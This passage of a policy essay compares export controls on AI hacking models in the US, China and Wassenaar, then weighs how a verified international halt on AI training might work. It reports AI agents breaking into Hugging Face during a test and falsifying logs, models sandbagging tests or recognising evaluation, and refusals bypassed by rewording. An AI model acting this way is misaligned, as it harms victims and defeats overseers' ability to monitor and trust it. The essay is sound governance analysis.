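2. If the company installs the model on its own cloud servers abroad, it exports the technology but could qualify for an automatic licence.
3. If the company gives the bank the weights to install in the bank's own data centre, it would need an ordinary licence.
4. If the company publishes the weights for everyone, it could again qualify for an automatic licence, which the ministry says would let exports go ahead almost as soon as the company files.

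The company would therefore find it easier to publish the weights for everyone than to give them to one Brazilian bank. This makes little sense as a way to keep a dangerous capability from hackers, but more sense as industrial policy, because Chinese companies have won users abroad by publishing their weights. The ministry says it wants to encourage open-source development and sharing.

In its letter, the United States treated a foreigner's use of Mythos over the internet as an export, while China would not apply export controls to the same use of a Chinese model. A foreign criminal could therefore send requests to a powerful Chinese model without the developer needing an export licence, although other Chinese laws or the company's own rules might still stop him.

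The draft would not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. ChinaTalk points out that this gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, by Shivam (2026), describes the uncertainty for Indian businesses that rely on such releases.

### The Chinese entries on hacking

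The draft covers hacking in separate entries. It would prohibit the export of "AI-driven malicious code generation and mutation technology" and, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, of technology for AI-assisted cyber attacks. It would require a licence to export "AI-assisted vulnerability discovery technology".

The ministry said that most of the listed technologies have specific technical indicators. Jincheng Tongda & Neal gives numbers for the large models but none for the hacking entries. The firm says the prohibited entries depend on use against highly sensitive systems, namely critical information infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems. Vulnerability discovery is restricted if it meets "relevant control conditions", and the firm attributes this more lenient treatment to the technology's value to both attackers and defenders. For AI agents, which use software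 tools to carry out a series of tasks, the draft's criteria also include how deeply they can carry out a task, how accurate they are and how often they succeed.

A test based on the target would be hard to apply to software. A program that writes malicious code for a hospital's servers may do so equally well for a ministry's, since both often run the same operating system. An exporter could say it designed the program for neither. Officials would then have to infer the purpose from marketing and customers, as Anderson recommended for intrusion software under the Wassenaar text.

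The ministry's reasons resemble the American ones. In Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a spokesperson warned that such technology could threaten "the shared security of humanity" if non-state actors or malicious entities acquired it. The ministry also said that China had adjusted its list before and would do so again, and promised to remove technologies that were no longer advanced.

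Part of the announcement took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before exporting any of the 40 technologies, and the rule also covers exports that were already under way. National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) advises companies negotiating deals to check what they could lawfully deliver and when. Registration does not authorize an export, but it gives officials a record of who is sending what abroad before they decide what to license. Wassenaar members had no such record for intrusion software when they added it to their control list in 2013.

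The public could comment until 15 November. Two days later, Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the new prohibitions and licence requirements as proposals. The duty to register continues until a final version takes effect.

### Three products under three definitions

The Wassenaar entries define a tool by what its maker designed it to do, the American letter named two products, and the Chinese draft mostly relies on thresholds and sensitive uses. The table applies each approach to three kinds of product.

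| Product | Wassenaar entries | American letter | Chinese draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model that can write exploits | Probably not covered, because it is not "specially designed" for intrusion | Covered only if it is Mythos 5 or Fable 5 | Transfer covered above any threshold; online use not covered |
| Narrow penetration-testing agent | Covered if designed to generate or control intrusion software, unless public | Not covered | Probably below the model thresholds; entries on agents or hacking may apply |
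| Open-weight model | Exempt once public | Not covered | Excluded once public; a new release above a threshold could get an automatic licence |

The Wassenaar wording works worst for a general-purpose model, because its developer trained it to write many kinds of software and exploits are only a small part of what it can write. The word "modified" could cover a version the developer specially trained to break into networks, which would look much more like the tools in entry 4.D.4. But a customer might get a similar result from the ordinary version with well-chosen instructions, and a licensing officer who looked only at the design would not detect this.

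Wassenaar's drafters would recognise the narrow agent most easily. A related example is an agent from the Chinese security company 360 that looks for flaws. According to a company text in 财经网's *360发布AI安全报告* (2026), the agent found 13 zero-days in Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, and the project's developers confirmed 12 of them. The company also claimed 3,432 flaws overall, of which regulators had confirmed 105. The Flowise result is better evidence because the software's own developers confirmed nearly all of it.

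360 argues that such results come from two sources, the general ability of a large model and the expert knowledge, tools and automatic checks that engineers build around it. The company sells the second, so it has an interest in promoting it. But if 360 is even partly right, a threshold on the model would miss much of the capability. The Wassenaar entries have a different gap, because 4.D.4 covers software that generates or controls intrusion software, and an agent that only finds flaws does neither. The entry would apply only if the agent also wrote exploits or directed planted code.

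A named-product control avoids these arguments because nobody has to decide what Fable 5 is, but it covers only the named model. A security company that had built its product on Fable could have switched to GPT-5.5 immediately, and officials would need a new letter for each new model. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could later work out which technical features concern it and publish a control under 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet on the regular list. Every developer would then know where the limit was, but BIS would first have to solve the definition problem that the letter let it avoid.

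### Models that anyone can download

On 13 June, the day after the first letter to Anthropic, the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) released its model GLM-5.2 with open weights. Cyber Security News' *China's New Zhipu AI Reportedly Matches Claude Mythos in Vulnerability Detection* says that the model reportedly equalled Mythos on some flaw-finding tasks but trailed American models more broadly. The claimed match is only in finding flaws, which Cloudflare's tests showed to be easier than exploiting them.

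A firmer example came in October, when Microsoft thanked "Yuki Chen using GLM from z.ai" for reporting flaws in its products. 爱范儿's *顶级白帽跳槽智谱，用AI挖微软漏洞，微软还得说谢谢* (2026) explains that Microsoft names researchers only after confirming the flaws. Chen had topped Microsoft's annual ranking of researchers five times, and announced at about the same time that he was joining Zhipu. The credit shows that GLM can help an outstanding expert, but not that it would let a beginner do the same. The case also exposes a weakness in the Chinese parameter threshold, because ChinaTalk found no Z.ai model above 2 trillion parameters.

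Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. A new licensing rule and the Pall Mall guidelines therefore both come too late for such a model. Its users can also retrain it to remove its safeguards.

An export control can still work before publication, when the developer holds the only copies. A government could require a licence for the release and test the model first. Neither the United States nor China has chosen to do this. The American rule of January 2025 covered only closed models, and the Chinese draft would license most open releases automatically. Khawam argues that export controls can also reduce the risk if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are the obvious chokepoint. Even Cody, who thinks controls on models are futile,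 accepts that restrictions on chipmaking equipment have slowed China.

A control on closed models may still give defenders time to repair software. The American government's AI testing centre, CAISI, judged in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 was comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. In May it had placed another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the frontier. If hacking ability follows the same pattern, defenders would have roughly half a year before an equivalent model became free to download. They could use that time well only if they had access to the stronger model, so the exemption for trusted partners mattered more to the policy than its late introduction suggests.

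### Benchmark scores as a fourth definition

Governments could instead define a controlled model by its results on a hacking test. For example, a rule might require a licence for any model that completes the British institute's 32-step attack in at least one run in five. This would measure the relevant ability directly and apply equally to a general-purpose model, a narrow agent and an open-weight model before release. The Chinese draft already takes a similar approach, using public rankings for models and success rates for agents.

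GPT-5.5's published result was one success in ten attempts, which is too few attempts to estimate its success rate precisely. At the 95% confidence level, the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, so it can't show whether the model was above or below a limit of 20%. Distinguishing a true rate of 10% from that limit with reasonable reliability would take roughly a hundred runs.

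Choosing the limit is also complicated because an attacker can try again. A model that succeeds in 10% of independent attempts has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20. On a real network the attempts would not be independent, since defenders might notice an early failure, but a model with a low score could still be dangerous.

Scores also depend heavily on the software around the model. Cloudflare estimated that a single session with an ordinary programming agent might usefully cover less than 0.1% of a 100,000-line repository. It got much better results by dividing the work into narrow questions, running many agents at once and having a second agent challenge the first one's findings. A licensing test would have to specify this software, and a customer who received the weights could build better software after the test.

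Officials would also have to decide whether to test a model with its safeguards on. Cloudflare found that Mythos Preview sometimes refused legitimate research and then agreed when someone worded the same task differently, so a test with safeguards on could underestimate what a persistent user could get. A test with them off would presumably have given Fable 5 the same score on 1 July as on 12 June, even though the government changed its decision after Anthropic added safeguards.

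A developer that wanted to avoid a licence could train its model to do badly on the known test, so the examiners would need to keep some tasks secret. One country could manage this within its borders, but an agreement between rivals would require China to accept an American examiner's score, or the reverse, without seeing the questions. The limit would also need regular revision, because a fixed hacking score would lose its purpose once a model that anyone could download had reached it. Wassenaar members similarly raised their threshold for computers as ordinary machines became faster.

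## Whether limits on selling hacking tools are a precedent for halting AI training

The American and Chinese controls of 2026 restrict who may receive or use an AI model. A halt would go further. States would stop their own companies from training more capable models once existing ones became dangerous enough at breaking into computers. Nobody has tried this, so Wassenaar and the Pall Mall Process offer only indirect evidence about it. Four differences make that evidence weak, though each is less clear-cut than it first looks.

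### Selling abroad and building at home

Neither Wassenaar nor the Pall Mall code stops a British company from developing whatever intrusion software it likes at home. A halt to AI training would forbid development itself, which is a much larger sacrifice. A company refused an export licence loses one customer, whereas a halt would stop the main work of some of a country's most valuable companies.

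States that struggled to limit sales of hacking tools might still agree to halt AI training, even though that would be a larger sacrifice. Wassenaar members had little reason to build an inspection system for a trade that few of them saw as a grave threat to themselves, and states have accepted far more intrusive checks when they thought the danger was greater. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites the New START treaty, which provided for 18 on-site inspections a year of American and Russian nuclear forces. But even strong checks last only as long as both sides want them, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

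Transfer and development are also hard to separate for AI. When the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' use of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic switched both models off for Americans too. Controls on chip exports limit what developers in the importing country can train. But governments have used these powers against rivals and, once, to restrict a finished model, not to stop their own companies from building new models.

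### The state's own programme

Both agreements leave out the hacking tools that governments write for themselves. A halt to AI training with the same exemption would accomplish almost nothing, because the United States and China are the states that most want AI cyber capability and could move the training into government laboratories.

A state that halts AI training gets its rival's halt in exchange, which could be worth more to it than its own next model. By contrast, a Wassenaar member that refuses to sell a hacking tool gets nothing from its rivals in return, and one of them may make the sale instead.

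*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models this exchange between a leading country and a follower. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, or learning from what the leader has already done. As the gap closes, there is less left to learn. Suppose the follower is 12 steps behind, makes one step a month by itself, and each month also copies a twelfth of the remaining gap. It starts at two steps a month, but its copying slows, so it needs a little more than eight months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, rather than the six its starting pace implies. A leader that pauses therefore risks somewhat less than its raw lead suggests.

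In Gan's model, the two countries can sustain an agreement if the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakout costs no more than either of them gains from cooperating. This condition is hard to meet because both have to see a gain. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A country has little reason to freeze the gap if it expects to overtake its rival or extend its lead.

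### Finding out in time

Investigators have usually found spyware only after a government had used it. For example, the attacks on Al Jazeera through online advertisements began in 2024, but the public did not learn how they worked until October 2026. A halt on AI training would fail if violations were found that late, because a finished model is a file that its owner can copy to other sites. The other parties to the halt would need a warning before the training ended.

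Inspectors have more time to detect a frontier training run than a spyware infection. An infection takes seconds, while *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes frontier training as using thousands of specialised chips for several months. An inspector who found a run halfway through could still report it before it finished.

However, this period gets shorter the longer a halt lasts. Suppose a hidden data centre can perform 10^25 operations a month, and a model at the frozen frontier takes 10^26 operations to train, so a secret run takes ten months. If the owner then doubles the hardware and finds a training method that needs half as many operations, the run takes two and a half months. Gan calls this the agreement's clock. In the paper's simulation, verified safety research that both sides match extends the agreement to month 25.5, and halving the cost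 of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. The assumptions are too rough to support figures this precise, but the finding that both measures extend the agreement is convincing.

Baker and colleagues also doubt that anyone could prevent violations indefinitely. They see verification as a way to understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. If that took longer than expected, states could slow chip manufacturing, at considerable cost. During a temporary halt, software companies could use existing models to repair security flaws, as Anthropic's partners were already doing in 2026.

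### Judging a model by its abilities or its training

An official can tell what a spyware control server is for from its design. Examiners have to test a model to learn how well it can hack, because nobody can read that from its weights. A customer can later improve the model's hacking ability with better surrounding software or more training.

The contrast is partly exaggerated, since officials and researchers spent years arguing about what penetration-testing tools were "specially designed" to do. More importantly, inspectors checking whether a state was observing a halt would need to establish whether forbidden training had taken place, which would not require measuring hacking ability. Baker and colleagues include halts among the rules that verification could cover, because further development would produce a new model with higher performance and a suspect training history.

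Testing would still matter when states decided whether models had become dangerous enough to start the halt, and later whether to end it. Rivals would have to agree on the results both times. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, among the limits of testing finished models. A model that recognises a test may behave differently.

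A rule about training may also miss the danger. Baker and colleagues accept that a limit on operations may not achieve a goal such as preventing harmful capabilities, and their methods do not necessarily cover small amounts of computing. A developer could stay below the limit and still get a better hacking tool by briefly training an existing model in network attacks.

### What large-scale training leaves visible

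The spyware market includes hundreds of companies, investors and people, many of them hard to trace. Frontier AI has only a few developers, and they all need chips that very few factories can make. Wasil and colleagues note that ASML, a Dutch company, supplies the lithography machines needed to make the latest generation of chips. An inspector who knows how many of these machines a factory has can estimate the maximum number of chips it could produce.

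Wasil and colleagues describe ten methods for detecting forbidden data centres or training runs, and at least one way to evade each. The table shows six of the methods.

| Method | What it can reveal | How a state might hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | Cooling units, heat, deliveries of equipment | Build underground, or pump the heat into a lake |
| Energy monitoring | Power use typical of a large group of chips | Put the data centre inside a power station |
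| Customs records | A surge in chip imports | Make chips at home, or use old ones |
| Whistleblowers | Secret sites and projects | Employ few people and watch them closely |
| Data centre inspections | Number and type of chips, activity logs | Hide hardware or falsify the logs |
| Chip location tracking | Chips moved to undeclared sites | Alter the hardware or fake the location |

A state can use the first four without the suspect's permission. Inspections need the suspect's consent, and location tracking needs an agreement on chip design. Chips already in circulation have no tracking, so a state with a large stock of them could avoid being tracked for several years.

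Power use is a particularly useful sign because nobody can train a large model without it. A rough estimate of the work done at a site is:

operations ≈ power × time × operations per unit of energy

A site that draws 50 megawatts for 30 days, with equipment that performs 3 × 10^11 useful operations per joule, can complete about 4 × 10^25 operations. If the measurement is off by 10%, the owner could hide 4 × 10^24 operations a month. In two and a half months that adds up to 10^25, which according to Wasil and colleagues is about the size of the largest training runs of 2024. The estimate also doesn't show whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions, since both draw power.

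### How a verification scheme would work

The scheme by Baker and colleagues is an attempt to close that gap between finding a data centre and knowing its use. Owners would confidentially declare their large groups of chips and what they used them for. The verifier, which could be a government or an international body, would then check the declarations. Suppose a developer declares a site with 20,000 chips and says that during the halt it only serves customers with an old model. The verifier has to establish four things:

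1. **The declared work really happened.** The verifier reruns a sample of it on a small computing cluster that both sides trust, and compares the results. The developer might prepare false code and data that pass the sample.
2. **The declared work was allowed.** The verifier tests the model and data for whatever the agreement forbids. The tests might miss something.
3. **The site did nothing else.** Devices on the cables between chips, or power meters, show whether the declared work accounts for all of the computing. The developer might hide a small run inside the margin of error.
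4. **There are no other sites.** The verifier uses chip records, intelligence and informants. The state might have a data centre that nobody has found.

A state that wants to cheat will try to evade the weakest check. If three of the four checks would each catch it nine times in ten and the last only three times in ten, its risk of discovery is close to 30%. Baker and colleagues therefore want several independent layers of evidence for every check. They identify six: security features built into chips, devices on network cables, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If each had a 30% chance of catching a violation and they were fully independent, at least one would catch it about 88% of the time. In practice some would fail together, because a state that can frighten employees out of reporting can also coach them for interviews.

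Developers would not want a rival's inspectors to see their weights or code. Baker and colleagues propose computers on which the verifier can run an agreed test and receive little more than a pass or a fail. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology non-profit, but those partners were cooperating. Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable. They think the technical layers of verification will remain open to evasion until engineers make substantial progress, but that states could start using whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence much sooner. Their report is a working paper that had not been peer reviewed.

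*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a 2025 draft treaty, apparently the one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that would control chips and also restrict research to prevent the premature creation of artificial superintelligence. Controlling chips alone would leave developers free to make progress through better data and training methods. Some research, such as work on spreading one training run across many small sites, could also undermine the inspections.

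Banning some AI research would revive the 2015 dispute in a harder form. Security researchers protested then because they thought they might need a licence to discuss their work with a foreign colleague, whereas under a ban some of the work itself would be illegal. The 2026 paper leaves open which research to forbid and raises the question of how inspectors could detect it. It would help inspectors that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, that few people can currently advance the frontier, and that AI systems, which also need chips, will probably do more of the research. But a small team could still make progress on paper, which monitoring electricity use would not detect.

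Newer assessments suggest that verification has moved slowly. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that many policies recur. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that international proposals depend on technology that is not ready, including meters on chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more hopeful, arguing in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often substitute for the missing technology. If they are right, a halt could begin before the technology is ready, but only between governments willing to let a rival's inspectors into their most sensitive data centres.

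### The Hugging Face break-in

A July 2026 incident offers some evidence on detection. During a cyber-security test, AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA.

The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to its incident report, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and the research group Redwood Research then investigated and published their findings on 26 August.

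That is very fast compared with most spyware cases. The public also learned who was responsible, which phone forensics labs can seldom establish. But the victim reported the attack before the developer had identified its own agents as the likely source. A training run that violated a halt would have no victim to report it, and a government hiding such a run would not cooperate with METR as OpenAI did.

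Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues that examining a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. The company recommends embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with roughly an employee's access. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators are the nearest equivalent to the forensic laboratories that exposed spyware, and have the advantage that they could watch training as it happens.

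The first results are mixed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the assessors credible partners but says the arrangement gives them less access than Altman had pledged.

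Independence is another concern. Anthropic will pay its first named evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, directly for the work, and the two companies already had a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter opposing assessors having other significant business with the laboratories they assess. The developers also keep considerable control over what outsiders see and publish. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the scheme may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

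In verifying a halt, embedded evaluators would help with the first three checks in Baker and colleagues' scheme but hardly at all with the fourth, because a company would not tell them about a secret site. Their reports would also have to satisfy a foreign government, and Beijing has no particular reason to trust an American non-profit's report on an American company. None of the September promises covers a Chinese developer.

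### What governments and companies agreed in September

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks, but not about limiting development. In Manhattan on 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks excluded chip export controls. Within a week, the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel and a regular dialogue.

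The United States and China used different names for the subject of their talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term, and China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference is harmless in a text that only commits the two sides to exchange views, but in a treaty it would matter whether "super intelligence" meant all AI or only systems more capable than today's.

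It is also unclear which incidents the incident channel would cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that entered a Chinese company's network and damaged nothing would fit Triolo's description but not Chan's. Triolo adds that both governments would first have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

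Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in control. That month, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and China promised greater cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. There seems to be no public record of the dialogue session due that month.

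The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is an agreement with companies rather than a foreign government. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company. The six companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee review the results.

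Like the Pall Mall code, the accord is soft law. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and that Trump called it "morally binding". The accord has two advantages over the code. Its signatories do the work it covers, whereas the best-known spyware vendors come from countries that stayed outside the Pall Mall Process. It also has dates attached, while the code sets no deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and would aim to have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

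Neither September agreement limits how capable a model may become. They could still provide some of what a halt would need, such as auditors who know what normal training looks like and officials in both capitals who know whom to call. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force. That would bind American companies but would not resolve the question of Chinese participation.

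### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a better precedent for a limit on development. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and almost every state has joined.

| Point | Wassenaar and Pall Mall | Chemical Weapons Convention | A halt on AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity limited | Transfers; the market in hacking tools | Development, production, possession, transfer and use | Training of more capable models |
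| States' own programmes | Mostly outside | Inside | Would have to be inside |
| Checks | Members' own reports, or none | Declarations and international inspections | Would have to work before training ends |
| Test of what is covered | Technical function, or who sells it | Purpose, with types and quantities of chemicals | Probably computing power, with ability tests as the trigger |

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention also had to deal with dual use. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ink and mustard gas. Under the Convention, a toxic chemical or its ingredients count as a weapon unless the owner intends them for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. An inspector can compare an ink maker's stock of thiodiglycol with its orders. Inspectors might check computing power for AI in a similar way, but less reliably, because a data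 centre can switch from serving customers to training models without anything entering or leaving the building.

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit plants that handle the listed chemicals. According to Wasil and colleagues, the inspectors tour the site, draw up a plan, inspect the equipment and go through the records, with more intensive inspections for more dangerous chemicals. A member can also request a challenge inspection, at short notice, of a site it suspects. Such access could expose forbidden training before it finished. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which also bans development but has no inspectors, shows what may happen without it. The Soviet Union, a founding member, ran a huge secret weapons programme for years.

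Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention have not been foolproof either. Syria joined in 2013 and declared its stockpile, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017. No member requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, so the measure most relevant to a secret AI project remained untested.

The Convention also had political advantages that a halt would lack. By the time states signed it in 1993, after more than a decade of negotiation, many generals doubted that chemical weapons were worth having. AI developers and their governments believe their next models are worth having, and Gan's calculations suggest that they could not spend a decade negotiating. Disarmament was also hard to reverse. The United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2023, and rebuilding such a stockpile would require new factories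 and take a long time. A developer that stopped training would still have its chips, staff and latest weights, and could resume the same day.
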